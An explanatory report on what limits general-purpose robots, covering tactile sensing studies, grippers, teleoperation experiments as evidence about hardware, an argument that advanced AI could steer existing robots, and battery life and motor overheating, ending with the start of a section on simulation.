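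| Task | Workspace cameras only | With touch | With wrist camera | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 82% | 50% | 72% |
| Insert a plug | 15% | 47% | 33% | 50% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 22% | 72% | 47% | 65% |

Touch more than tripled the success rate on all three tasks when the robot had no wrist camera. A wrist camera gave about half as much improvement as touch, so vision can make up for part of the missing sense of touch. Touch made no difference when the robot only had to put a rigid block in a box. Even with both touch and a wrist camera, the robot inserted the plug only half the time. The researchers tested one robot, one kind of sensor and one learning method.

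Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContactBench 1.0*, found almost the opposite. They used more detailed sensors, with a camera behind gel, and compared two vision-only policies with versions that also used touch. Each policy trained on 100 demonstrations per task and made 30 attempts. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did no better with touch:

| Task | π0.5, vision only | Version with touch |
|---|---|---|
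| Thread a nut onto a screw | 14 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Tighten a screw with an Allen key | 17 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| Plug in a charger | 6 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Turn a doorknob and open the door | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The other pair of policies showed no clear benefit from touch either. Some failures happened because the sensor covered only the inside of the fingertip, so it couldn't detect when the back of the finger hit something. Others came from the policies themselves. People who demonstrated plugging in the charger felt around for the holes, and the sensors recorded this, but the policies didn't learn to search. With the Allen key, the policies tended to stop turning when the key slipped in the gripper, apparently because they responded to the slip as if the screw were tight.

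The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Yang and colleagues added touch to an otherwise identical policy, while Xiang and colleagues compared published systems that also differed in design and earlier training. ContactBench therefore shows that a robot can have a good sensor and still make poor use of it. *SimpleTouch* (2026) supports this reading. Its policy succeeded 77.5% of the time across six tasks, compared with 45.2% for the next-best touch policy without earlier training on touch. Both policies trained on the same 50 demonstrations per task, so the gap came from how they used touch.

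A robot can also use touch to detect that it has failed. In *Visible Touch* (2026), a robot had to pick up a transparent tube, which is hard to see. If it missed, the policy with touch tried again, but the policy without touch didn't, probably because it couldn't detect that the gripper was empty.

General language models may be able to use touch too. *GPT-6 Astra Is a Native Visuo-Tactile Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's model received images from touch sensors, its success rate rose from 30% to 90% at pulling out a key and from 60% to 100% at inserting an object in a hole. These figures come from a list of tasks on which touch helped, so they don't show how often touch helps overall.

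Better sensors would therefore remove one limit, but the policies that use them would soon become the next. Cheap pads and a standard learning method were enough for a large improvement on Toyota's robot, whereas the ContactBench robot already had good sensors and was limited by its policies. Few laboratories have reached this stage. Of the 113 papers Abuelsamen reviewed, only eight used a policy that read real touch sensors on the hand, and several of those recorded only whether each sensor was touching something.

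### How much robots can do without human-like hands

Much useful work needs neither fingers nor touch. Brooks himself points out that the two-jawed gripper, a design from the 1960s, is still the most common robot hand, and that one German company sells more than 1,000 varieties. Suction cups handle many parcels better than fingers would. Brooks is arguing against companies that promise a humanoid that can do any manual job, and his argument is much weaker against robots with narrower jobs.

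Grippers can also do more than Brooks expected. He cited Holson's household tasks as examples of what humanoids would have to master, and Physical Intelligence's simple grippers soon managed most of them without force sensors. They failed at one he singled out, hanging up a dress shirt with a sleeve inside out, but only because they were too wide. In ContactBench, Xiang and colleagues divide everyday handling into eight skills and consider six possible for a single arm with a two-jawed gripper. The other two are holding several objects at once and turning an object within the hand. Even turning objects may not require a human-like hand shape. Pei cites a review of 125 papers that found no benefit from it, though other researchers disagree.

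The boldest reply is that good enough hands already exist. The Economist wrote in December 2026 that the top robot hands "now match, or surpass, the dexterity of a human hand." That contradicts two earlier articles. Axios' *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job* (January 2026) called humanoids' hands too clumsy for most jobs, and the World Economic Forum's *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation* (June 2026) identified hands as the bottleneck.

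The Economist doesn't cite a hand, test or researcher for its claim about dexterity. The same article reports Ludovic Righetti's remark that robot hands are less sensitive, so "dexterity" presumably refers only to movement. The claim is defensible in that sense, because leading hands have almost as many joint movements as a person's, and many can form all 33 grasps in a standard classification. But Pei notes that even very cheap hands now pass this test, so it no longer separates good hands from bad ones. One of them, BiDexHand, can form all 33 grasps, but its fingertips push with an average peak force of only 2.14 N, about a thirtieth of an adult's pinch.

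## What remotely controlled robots show about hardware

Having a person control a robot can sometimes show whether its body is good enough for useful work, which specifications alone can't do. If the robot can do a task with a person steering it but not on its own, its body is good enough for that task. It needs better control, which could mean better algorithms, more data or both. For example, people drove cars well for about a century before computers could, so engines and brakes weren't the reason self-driving cars progressed slowly.

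In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra asks whether "bad bodies" or "bad brains" keep humanoids from being very useful now. She leans towards brains, as she does for self-driving cars. Roboticists have been producing evidence on this question for almost two decades by having people steer robots, initially for demonstration videos and later to record training data.

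### From Stanford's PR1 to Tesla's bartenders

Around 2008, Keenan Wyrobek and Eric Berger, two graduate students at Stanford, built a wheeled robot called PR1. Videos listed in Stanford's *The making of PR1 (aka “Rosie”)* show the robot cleaning up a room, unloading a dishwasher, feeding someone and bringing a beer. People were steering it, according to the project page at Stanford.

In February 2026, Epoch AI still rated tidying a bedroom as validated only in the lab. Robot hardware good enough for simple tidying therefore existed nearly 18 years before robots could do the job without a human operator even under controlled conditions.

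Later systems showed the same thing with cheaper hardware. With ALOHA, the cheap teleoperation kit, the operator moves one pair of arms by hand and a second pair copies the movements. Students at Stanford put a version on wheels and operated it to vacuum, make coffee, empty a dishwasher and fold laundry. Its hands are simple two-fingered grippers. The operator's controls and a laptop accounted for roughly a third of its cost, or $10,000.

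Surgeons have operated on patients through the da Vinci robot since about 2000. For more than two decades it gave them a magnified three-dimensional view but almost no feeling of force, so they judged how hard they were pulling by watching the tissue stretch. This shows that people can do some very delicate work through a robot while feeling almost nothing of what it touches. It is poor evidence about general-purpose hands, because da Vinci's instruments are specialised and surgeons need long training to use them.

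In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at the launch of the company's Cybercab. Understanding AI concludes that the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software wasn't, so Tesla apparently had people control the robots remotely.

### How well people steer robots

In *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often operators failed and how long the same tasks took by hand, neither of which videos show. For each of ten household tasks, such as folding a towel, pouring water and scooping rice, they recorded 40 attempts with bare hands and 40 with each of four ways of steering the same pair of robot arms. The operators had more than three months of experience with remote control. The totals and ratios below are calculated from the results for each task.

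| Method | Successes in 400 attempts | Time compared with bare hands |
|---|---|---|
| Bare hands | 397 | 1 |
| Virtual reality | 309 | 6 to 17 times as long |
| Copying arms, no force feedback | 328 | 5 to 12 times |
| Copying arms with force feedback | 360 | 4 to 10 times |
| Copying arms with learned guidance | 394 | 4 to 9 times |

The researchers invented the learned guidance, which used a network trained on 500 recorded attempts to estimate whether the operator's current movement was likely to end in failure. When failure was likely, the controls became stiffer in that direction, and the operator felt a gentle push towards a safer movement.

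The operators failed 91 times with virtual reality and six times with guidance, using the same arms, gripper and hand. Nearly all the virtual-reality failures therefore came from how people controlled the robot. Someone who saw only the virtual-reality results might have blamed the hardware for a failure rate of almost a quarter.

Guidance helped much less with speed. Pouring a cup of water took 12 seconds by hand and 78 seconds with guidance. *TeleDex* (Rayyan, Gilles and Cui, 2026) reports a smaller gap with beginners. Seven people who had never used the system steered a robot that had a many-fingered hand, using a phone strapped to one wrist to track their fingers with its camera. After two minutes of practice, all of them managed to move three objects back and forth, press marked piano keys in order, and take an object out of an egg carton. These tasks took them 74, 76 and 19 seconds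 on average, compared with 23, 21 and 7 seconds for a person using bare hands. The beginners took about three times as long, but the bare-handed person worked at the unhurried pace of someone demonstrating for a robot.

Learned policies are similarly slow. Physical Intelligence's robots took four to ten times as long as people on most of Benjie Holson's household tasks. The tasks differ, so the ratios aren't directly comparable, but the similarity may not be a coincidence. Those policies learned by imitating operators, and a policy that copies slow demonstrations will tend to be slow. The demonstrations of turning a sock inside out, for example, averaged nearly three minutes each.

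Operators can do without touch for simple grasps. *Design, Control, and Teleoperation of a Dexterous Robotic Hand* (2026) reports a test in which the operator had only visual feedback. The robot hand had to grasp an object and keep it in place while the hand turned, and it succeeded at least 80% of the time with each of ten objects. *ViHaTeleop* (2026) reports that when nine operators received feedback from touch sensors, their success rates rose on all six tasks, by 2 to 16 percentage points. Moving an egg and putting a peg in a hole also became about 12% faster, but passing an object from hand to hand became 40% slower.

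### The argument that an AI could simply steer the robots

Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that automated AI research would not quickly solve robotics. Even perfect software would be limited by weak and insensitive robot hands, and better hands require new materials that engineers have to test physically. A commenter on the essay questions why the AI would have to do robotics research at all. The commenter is probably Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has made a related argument about the price of robots under his own name.

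The comment assumes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI until it is far more capable than people. It then reasons roughly as follows:

1. People become fairly good at steering an unfamiliar robot after "hours not years of practice."
2. An AI produced by an intelligence explosion would learn to steer one at least as well as a person.
3. Such an AI could therefore operate existing robots within hours, and robotics in general would become no harder than robotics with a person at the controls.

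An AI that could learn each new machine from a little practice, as people do, would remove the need to train a policy for each robot and task. It would also make the shortage of robot data much less important.

The first step is broadly right if "fairly good" means able to finish the task. Rayyan and colleagues' beginners needed only minutes to reach that level. But Zhou and colleagues' operators were still at least four times slower than bare hands after months of experience, and surgeons need far more than hours of practice. The need for longer practice is only a small problem for the argument, since an AI could practise on many robots at once and share what it learned on each.

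The second step is harder to check because no such AI exists, but people are already trying a weaker version of the idea. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) says language models such as Claude could control almost any robot connected to the internet, without new sensors, motors or onboard chips. He thinks this could spread intelligence through existing robots very quickly. He writes that the models are still far less capable than dedicated systems, and that their thinking time and the internet connection both add delay.

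An AI that is too slow to steer a robot could instead write a faster program to steer it. Import AI (2026) describes coding agents that developed policies for real two-armed robots on their own and reached 99% success on a few tasks, including cutting a zip tie and putting pins in a box. This is closer to automated robotics research than to remote control. It still requires time on real robots, but apparently not new hardware.

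If all three steps hold, robots would become as useful as the best operator could make them, which is less than "solving robotics." That would be a very large change for pouring water or tidying a room, but it would change nothing for tasks that no operator can do with the available hands. Damon Binder goes further in AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, arguing that the machinery such an AI would need is relatively straightforward to build. Remote control can't show how hard the missing machines would be to build, because it only provides evidence about machines that already exist.

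### Where the comparison misleads

An operator's success shows that the robot's body can do the task, but a failure may be due to either the body or the method of controlling it. *TypeTele* (2025) compared two ways of steering a robot hand. The standard method copied the operator's finger positions, which works poorly when the robot's fingers have different proportions. The new method used a set of hand postures suited to particular jobs, such as holding scissors or a spray bottle. With it, operators completed some tasks that they could not complete with the standard method. Testing only the standard method would have made the hand seem inadequate.

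Delay in remote control also makes a robot's hardware look worse than it is. In 2023, HeraldNet's *Robots are coming, but with humans at the controls* described about six operators in the Philippines who wore virtual-reality headsets to steer a London start-up's robots. London is about 11,000 kilometres away, so light in a glass fibre needs at least a tenth of a second to travel there and back. In that time, a robot arm like Physical Intelligence's receives five commands. An AI running near the robot would avoid this delay, though it might add a longer one of its own.

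Reports that operators "lack touch" often don't separate two cases. In some systems, the robot has touch sensors but the operator can't feel what they measure. An AI could read those sensors directly, so it might do better than a person controlling the same robot. In other systems, the robot has no touch sensors, which is a hardware limit that neither a person nor an AI can remove.

Demonstration videos have the opposite bias, because a company can show only its best attempt and can have someone off camera put a dropped cup back within the robot's reach. Sanctuary AI's *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* says that people steer the company's robots in most of the videos in one of its series. Sanctuary is defending its own practice, but it is open about it.

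Even careful experiments involve too few attempts to show that a robot's body is reliable. With guidance, operators poured water successfully in 40 of 40 attempts, but they would have had about a 5% chance of doing so even if the true failure rate were 7%. To show with similar confidence that the robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, they would need about 3,000 successes in a row.

It is hard to tell whether remote control is slow because of the arms or the pilots. A better pilot won't help if the arms can't move any faster, but there is some evidence that they can. Zhou and colleagues used the xArm 7, a commercial robot arm. Rayyan and colleagues steered the same model to catch moving objects and block shots like a goalkeeper, though they didn't report how often it missed. An arm that can catch a moving object presumably doesn't need 78 seconds to pour a cup of water, so a faster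 pilot could probably recover some of the lost time.

None of these experiments measured endurance. Zhou and colleagues paused for two minutes between sets of attempts, partly to stop the equipment from overheating. A factory operator would want to know how the equipment performs without pauses and after a year of use.

Demonstrations with remotely controlled robots also don't settle what the robots would cost. Byrnes suggests looking at the prices of remotely controlled robots, since the price of an autonomous one includes the cost of developing its software. He found one home robot advertised at under $10 a day and a much stronger industrial machine leased for about $5,000 a month. But he warned that the home robot might never have been a real product and that the industrial one might have been discontinued.

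Even if existing robot bodies are good enough for many jobs, their slow pace under remote control helps explain why companies rarely hire people in low-wage countries to steer them. Suppose an operator earns $3 an hour and the robot works at a fifth of human speed (the numbers are invented). Work that takes a person one hour then costs $15 in wages and puts five hours of wear on the robot. The scarcity of such services is therefore only weak evidence that the bodies can't do the work. Replacing the operator with AI would eliminate the wages, but the AI would have to work much faster than the operator to reduce the wear.

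### An experiment that would measure the gap

A laboratory could separate the effects of control and hardware more directly by testing the same tasks with a skilled operator steering a robot, a learned policy controlling the same robot, and a person using their bare hands. It would have to choose the tasks in advance and count every attempt. The results might look like this (all the numbers are invented).

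| Task | Bare hands | Operator | Policy alone | What limits success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a towel | 100% | 95% | 60% | Mostly control |
| Thread a needle | 95% | 5% | 0% | The body or the operator's controls |
| Sort parcels | 100% | 97% | 97% | Little; speed and cost matter more |

The performance gap between a human operating the robot remotely and a policy controlling it shows at least how much better control could gain, since a more skilled operator might do better still. The gap between a person working with bare hands and one operating the robot reflects both the limits of the robot's body and the faults of the remote controls. The laboratory should also record how long tasks take and run the robot for whole shifts to see what breaks.

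Zhou and colleagues have done two of the three parts. They compared bare hands with operators but didn't test a policy working alone. Their guidance network already outputs a suggested movement at every moment, so testing it without the operator would be a fairly small addition. But they trained it to assist a person, so it might do badly by itself.

For tasks like threading the needle, the person could also try holding the robot's gripper and working it directly, as people do when they record training data with handheld grippers. If they succeed, the gripper is good enough, and the fault lies in the arm or the controls. If they still can't do it after practising, the robot probably needs a better gripper, and a more intelligent pilot is unlikely to help.

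## Batteries and motors as limits on mobile robots

A robot that folds a towel well under remote control might still be unable to fold towels all day, because its battery could run out or its motors could overheat. An arm bolted to a factory floor needs no battery and has room for larger motors, so both problems mainly affect mobile robots.

### How long a charge lasts

A robot's running time is the usable energy in its battery divided by the average power it draws:

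running time = usable energy ÷ average power

A robot with 2 kilowatt-hours of usable energy that draws 500 watts can work for 2,000 ÷ 500 = 4 hours. An eight-hour shift would take 4 kilowatt-hours. A battery pack that stores 180 watt-hours per kilogram, including its casing and cooling, would need to weigh about 22 kilograms to supply that.

This estimate is too low because, as the Hindustan Times points out, a larger battery makes a robot heavier, which runs the battery down faster. Suppose the robot weighs 60 kilograms with its original 11-kilogram pack and its power use rises in proportion to its weight. The 22-kilogram pack would then last just under seven hours, and a full shift would need a pack of about 29 kilograms.

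The table shows what makers claim for recent humanoids. The figures come from Boston Dynamics' *Atlas spec sheet* (2026), Figure's *F.03 Battery Development*, Fox News' *Humanoid robot swaps its own battery to work 24/7*, The Robot Report, Fakti.bg's *The Digit 5 humanoid robot can work for more than 20 hours*, and *Galbot's S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours* (Gonzales, 2026).

| Robot | Claimed running time | Conditions |
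|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics Atlas | 4 hours | 2 hours with heavy lifting |
| Figure 03 | 5 hours | "At peak performance" |
| UBTech Walker S2 | 2 hours per battery | Walking; 4 hours standing; carries two batteries |
| Agility Digit | Up to 8 hours | "Depending on usage" |
| Agility Digit 5 | 90 minutes | After a 9-minute charge |
| Galbot S1 | 8 hours | Laboratory test at 60% average speed |

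These claims are hard to compare because each maker chooses its own conditions. Agility Robotics itself claimed only up to four hours for Digit in March 2025. Figure's battery holds 2.3 kilowatt-hours, so running for five hours means drawing an average of 460 watts. "Peak performance" therefore presumably doesn't mean that all the motors work at their limits.

Measured running times are much rarer. *Stay Seated* (2026), a study of a humanoid on a wheeled chair, measured the robot's battery power at 111 watts standing and 101 watts sitting, recording each posture for one minute. At those rates its 421-watt-hour battery would last 3.8 hours standing or 4.2 hours sitting, but these are extrapolations for a robot that does no work.

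The small difference between standing and sitting suggests that the leg motors used little of the power. The four-legged robot Spot is similar. Its 564-watt-hour battery typically lasts 90 minutes in use and 180 minutes with the motors off, according to Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications*, so about half of its power goes to computers, sensors and other electronics.

Better algorithms can therefore extend running time, but only up to a point. *ECO* (2026) trained a small humanoid to walk with little energy, and its motors used about a sixth of the power they needed with a conventional controller. Compared with a standard reinforcement-learning method, power use fell by a smaller factor of 2.3. If Spot's motors also needed only a sixth of their power, its battery would still last only about two and a half hours instead of one and a half, because the electronics would draw as much as before.

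### Torque, heat and gears

A motor's torque, or turning force, is proportional to the current in its windings, but the heat in those windings is proportional to the current squared. Doubling the torque therefore quadruples the heat. The motor heats up even when the robot holds a box still and does no mechanical work.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RAIPAL*, describe a robot arm built at the South Korean university KAIST, with unusually complete measurements. The actuator at the front of the shoulder weighs 1.5 kilograms. It can produce 64 newton-metres continuously, enough to hold about 6.5 kilograms a metre away, while giving off 43 watts of heat. Its peak torque is 180 newton-metres, for which the square rule gives:

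(180 ÷ 64)² × 43 ≈ 340 watts of heat

It can sustain that for only 26 seconds.

The continuous torque figure is also based on a room at 20°C and a motor allowed to reach 80°C. In a kitchen at 40°C, the motor could shed only two-thirds as much heat, which would reduce its continuous torque by about 18%.

Gears let a small, fast motor produce a large torque at low speed. If the motor turns N times for each turn of the joint, the gears multiply its torque by N, minus losses to friction. But they also make the joint feel heavier. When the joint turns at speed ω, the motor's rotor turns at Nω, so its energy of motion is:

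½J(Nω)² = ½(N²J)ω²

Here J is the rotor's inertia, its resistance to being sped up or slowed down. A gear ratio of N makes this inertia N² times as large at the joint. The KAIST shoulder has a ratio of 22 to 1. With the same motor and a ratio of 100 to 1, the rotor would feel about 20 times as heavy to anyone who pushed the arm, and the arm would hit a plate in its way much harder.

*Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (Sunbeam, 2025) explains that high gear ratios also slow a joint's response to force, so even a strong robot may be unable to touch things safely and responsively. Friction also wastes energy. *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1* (Deniz, Vega and Parsons, 2026) found that friction was the largest loss in five of the seven joints in the robot's arm, and heat in the windings was the largest in the other two. Lower gear ratios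 would reduce the friction, but the motors would need more current to produce the same torque.

For these reasons, Sunbeam considers peak torque a poor measure of a robot's strength. When a person walks, for example, the ankle does most of its work while turning quickly, at 8 to 12 radians per second (roughly one and a half turns per second). A robot ankle that produces high torque at a standstill may be too weak at that speed.

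### Motors compared with muscle

Kim and colleagues based their design on measurements of young men, and aimed to match a person stronger than about 84% of them. The table compares this person's arm with the robot's. The human mass is an estimate that includes the muscles needed for similar movements.

| | Human arm | KAIST arm |
|---|---|---|
| Mass without the hand | 12.3 kg | 8.9 kg |
| Peak shoulder torque | 115 N·m | 180 N·m for 26 seconds |
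| Shoulder torque it can hold indefinitely | About 17 N·m | 64 N·m |
| Top elbow speed | 22 radians per second | 24 radians per second |

The robot's advantage is largest for sustained loads. According to an old rule in ergonomics, people can hold a load indefinitely only if holding it takes less than about 15% of their maximum strength. The robot moved a 5-kilogram disc in each hand for 25 minutes and 20 kilograms in one hand for a minute. In a pitching motion, the end of its arm moved about 30% faster than an average person's.

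The robot's peak torque is 120 newton-metres per kilogram of actuator, and the torque it can sustain for half an hour is about 37. If the shoulder actuator held its half-hour torque at half its unloaded speed, it would deliver about 360 watts, or 240 watts per kilogram, compared with about 17 watts per kilogram for a fit cyclist who sustains 250 watts with perhaps 15 kilograms of leg muscle.

Motors are usually more efficient than muscle too. Muscle turns roughly a quarter of the energy in food into work, while the gearbox in the KAIST shoulder passes on about 90% of the motor's power. People can keep working longer than robots mainly because their fuel stores more energy per kilogram. A kilogram of fat holds about 10,000 watt-hours, so even at 25% efficiency it supplies about 2,500 watt-hours of work, about 14 times the energy in a kilogram of the battery pack described earlier.

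Electric motors can match a human arm for strength, speed and stamina, at least in a laboratory. Kim and colleagues haven't yet put their robotic arm on a complete humanoid, and it ends at the wrist, leaving out the hand, where space for motors is tightest.

### Overheating in practice

Overheating is a serious obstacle to running robots continuously, according to Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts. He writes that a human-sized robot produces about twice as much heat as a person and lacks the body's ways of getting rid of it.

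*Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes entering a Unitree G1 in the World Humanoid Robot Games. In early trials, a protective shutdown stopped the robot's motors after about 50 metres, and it fell. The team then trained its policy to use less torque at the hips, added metal plates to conduct heat away, and made the robot slow down if any motor's drive electronics reached 120°C.

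In the 100 metres, the robot reached that temperature after 22 seconds and finished in 24.3. It ran the 1,500 metres more slowly, in under eight minutes, and the temperature peaked at 119°C. The fixes evidently worked without new motors, but the researchers couldn't repeat the races to find out how much each one had helped.

Few jobs involve running, but overheating also affects lifting. In tests for *FALCON* (2025), a humanoid's wrist motors overheated so quickly that it struggled to carry more than 2 kilograms per arm. In a simulation that ignored heat, the same policy let the robot carry over 3 kilograms. The real robot could still pull a cart, because that needed only short bursts of torque.

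*Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) used real failures to fit a model of how a humanoid's smaller joints heat up as it swings from bar to bar. In the model, a joint eventually overheats if it sustains a fifth of its stall torque, which is the most torque it can produce while stationary. For these joints, a fifth is 8 newton-metres, enough to hold about 1.6 kilograms half a metre from the joint, ignoring the arm's own weight.

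Heat also makes motors weaker. In endurance tests of a fast four-legged robot, *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) found that rising temperatures weakened the motors' magnetic fields and increased the resistance of their windings. The motors then needed more current for the same torque, which produced more heat, until they could no longer keep the robot balanced at high speed.

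Commercial robots have had similar trouble. Digitimes (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that Tesla had paused orders for Optimus parts while it revised the robot, whose problems included overheating joint motors, short-lived transmissions and a battery that didn't last long enough. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* identifies the forearm as the part that failed most often, and lists its tight packaging and heat among the difficulties. Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next robot, partly to make the heat easier to manage.

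Engineers have known for years how to cool robots better. RoboticsTomorrow's *This Robot Can Do More Push-Ups Because It Sweats* (2016) partly credits liquid-cooled motors for the SCHAFT robot's success at an earlier robotics competition. The University of Tokyo's Kengoro had no room for fans or a radiator, so its designers let water seep out of its metal skeleton and evaporate. According to IEEE Transmitter (2016), a cup of water could last half a day, depending on how hard the robot worked.

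Liquid cooling has recently helped humanoids run long distances. In Beijing's first half marathon for robots, in 2025, only six of 21 finished, and the winner took more than two hours and 40 minutes. A year later, a robot made by Honor, a smartphone company, beat the human world record by seven minutes. *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the robot's cooling system circulated more than four litres of liquid a minute. Du Xiaodi, an engineer at Honor, told PBS that the technology could have industrial uses. However, liquid cooling adds weight and takes up space, which is less of a problem in a hip than in a wrist.

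### How fast batteries and motors improve

The first commercial lithium-ion cells, sold in 1991, stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram. *The Complete Guide to Humanoid Robot Battery Selection*, published by the battery seller CM Batteries, gives a figure of 250 to 300 for today's mainstream cells. That is an increase of about 3.6% a year, which would double the energy per kilogram in roughly 20 years.

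Robot makers have improved their batteries for a while by packing cells more efficiently. Figure says it increased its battery's energy density by 94% over three generations. The first generation used bulky modules in a backpack, while the current pack's case also serves as part of the robot's torso. But a pack can't exceed the energy density of its cells. For the 180 watt-hour-per-kilogram pack in the earlier example, even weightless packaging would increase its energy density by only 40 to 65%.

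A different chemistry could raise the cells' own limit considerably. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison are developing a battery that consumes aluminium and draws oxygen from the air. The university's *Aluminum air battery cuts robot energy storage mass* reports a 41% saving in storage mass, and says the battery might reach 1,000 watt-hours per kilogram if the robot could collect water from its surroundings. A person has to insert fresh aluminium when the old piece runs out, though this takes less than a minute. Most alternatives to lithium-ion are not yet on sale, according to GlobalSpec's *Humanoid robots are tripping over their high energy demands*.

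Motor performance also depends on materials, especially the resistance of copper and the strength of magnets when hot. The Hindustan Times credits the drone industry with smaller, stronger and more efficient motors that robot makers can adapt. Higher voltage also helps because it delivers the same power with less current, heat and wiring. But The Robot Report notes that motors generate voltage spikes when they brake hard, which the electronics in the joint must withstand.

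Comparing whole arms gives a rough idea of the pace of progress. Kim and colleagues list an arm from 2017 that weighed 9 kilograms, almost the same as theirs. The older arm could lift 15 kilograms briefly and 7 continuously, while the new one can lift 20 briefly but only 5 continuously. Peak payload therefore rose by about 3% a year. Two arms are too few to establish a trend, and Kim and colleagues also wanted theirs to be fast, but peak strength can clearly improve without sustained strength improving too.

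Some researchers hope to replace motors. Inference Magazine describes work funded by ARIA, a UK government research agency, on several kinds of artificial muscle. One is a stack of electrodes with liquid droplets between the layers, which squeezes together when current flows. Another is a rubbery material that contracts like muscle but still needs a very high voltage. Other teams are working on braided tubes driven by air or liquid, soft pouches of moving fluid, and synthetic fibres.

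Artificial muscles would be most useful in small joints, because motors produce less torque for their weight as they get smaller. Halving every dimension of a motor, with the same current per square millimetre of wire, reduces its mass to an eighth but its torque to a sixteenth. The muscle materials would still have to survive months of use, which many touch sensors have failed to do. ARIA also funds three attempts to use fewer gearboxes. One replaces the gears with magnets, one shrinks an existing magnetic actuator that moves in a straight line, and one uses clutches to share a single gearbox among several joints.

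### Workarounds, and the jobs where they fail

Newman suspects that battery life won't hold robots back, because engineers can find ways around it. The simplest is to swap batteries. Atlas swaps its own in three minutes, so it loses about 1% of its working time if a battery lasts four hours, or about 2% if heavy lifting drains it faster. A battery takes 90 minutes to charge, so one spare per robot should be enough even then. Infobae's *El robot humanoide que no necesita humanos* (2026) points out that the robot still needs prepared swapping stations and regular maintenance.

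A company can also buy more robots to cover charging time. The Robot Report describes a 2-to-1 ratio of operating to charging time for Digit, so three robots keep two at work. The claimed 10-to-1 ratio for Digit 5 would mean eleven robots for every ten at work, or nearly 22 hours of work a day from each one. That is consistent with Agility's target of more than 20 hours, but Ticong (2026) reports in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* that the company has yet to demonstrate that target with customers. Some of those customers want one robot to cover three shifts.

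Robots have already worked long days. At Expo 2025, according to *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026), two copies of a remotely operated android took turns so that one could be available while the pavilion was open, from 10 a.m. to 9 p.m. Figure says its robots worked ten-hour shifts at BMW and ran for more than 1,250 hours in total.

Many jobs don't require a walking robot. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm, so it can run on mains power. A robot that stays in one kitchen could use a cable. Newman points out that wheeled robots can carry more weight, which allows bigger batteries and motors, but they can't climb stairs, step over clutter or lean to reach into a cupboard.

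The workarounds fail when a robot has to work far from a charger and legs are the only practical way to get around. Such jobs include searching a collapsed building, carrying loads up a mountain and, in everyday life, guiding a blind person. In *Do Looks Matter?* (2025), a study of preferences for a robotic guide dog, most of the people interviewed wanted a battery that lasts at least 8 to 12 hours. Spot, a robot shaped roughly like a dog, runs for 90 minutes. Survey participants in the study were more willing to accept a shorter battery life if they had a spare, but two interviewees worried that a spare would be too heavy to carry.

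Heat also slows charging. Spot takes about 50 minutes to charge to 80% on its dock at 25°C, but two and a half hours at 35°C. In homes, a bigger battery is a fire risk. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, notes that some safety standards set the threshold for a large battery at 1 kilowatt-hour, and that batteries above that are usually expected to be in commercial or industrial buildings. Figure's battery is already more than twice that size.

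Battery life mostly affects what robots cost and where they can work. It has little effect on how well they work, since a robot that succeeds only half the time at turning a sock inside out wouldn't do better if it were plugged in. Motor heat is more serious because it can prevent a robot from doing a task at all. A humanoid whose wrists overheat while it carries 3 kilograms would still overheat if it were plugged in. It would need stronger motors, better cooling or a way to carry the load closer to its body.

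## How far simulation can replace real experience

The humanoid whose wrists overheated could carry more in simulation than in reality, because the simulation ignored heat. If simulations had no such errors, robots could do the practice and tests they now need in simulation instead of in the physical world, given enough computing power. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern simulators run thousands of robots at once on graphics chips, faster than real time. As a hypothetical example, 10,000 simulated robots each running ten times as fast as a real one would produce 100,000 hours of experience every hour, enough to fill Ken Goldberg's 100,000-year data gap in about a year. With error-free simulations, automated AI researchers could also do most robotics research on computers.

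### One step of a simulation

A simulator advances time in small steps, often of a thousandth of a second. For a 1-kilogram block on a table, each step goes roughly as follows:

1. The simulator works out how the block would move if it touched nothing. Gravity would give it a downward speed of 9.8 × 0.001 = 0.0098 metres per second.
2. It looks for surfaces that touch or are about to, and measures the gap between them. Here the gap is zero.
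3. It solves for the forces that stop the surfaces from overlapping. A push of 9.8 newtons from the table cancels the fall.
4. It adds friction, which can resist sliding only up to a limit. If the friction coefficient is 0.4, the limit is 0.4 × 9.8 ≈ 3.9 newtons. A finger that pushes sideways with 3 newtons doesn't move the block, and one that pushes with 5 newtons does.
5. It updates the block's speed and position, and starts again.

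The third step depends on a rule about each possible contact:

gap ≥ 0, force ≥ 0, gap × force = 0

The gap and the force are never both positive, because a table can't push on a block that it doesn't touch.

*A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026) explains that this rule describes what contact does without modelling its cause. Real contact forces come from atoms that repel each other and from microscopic bumps that catch and deform, which nobody can fully simulate for a whole robot.

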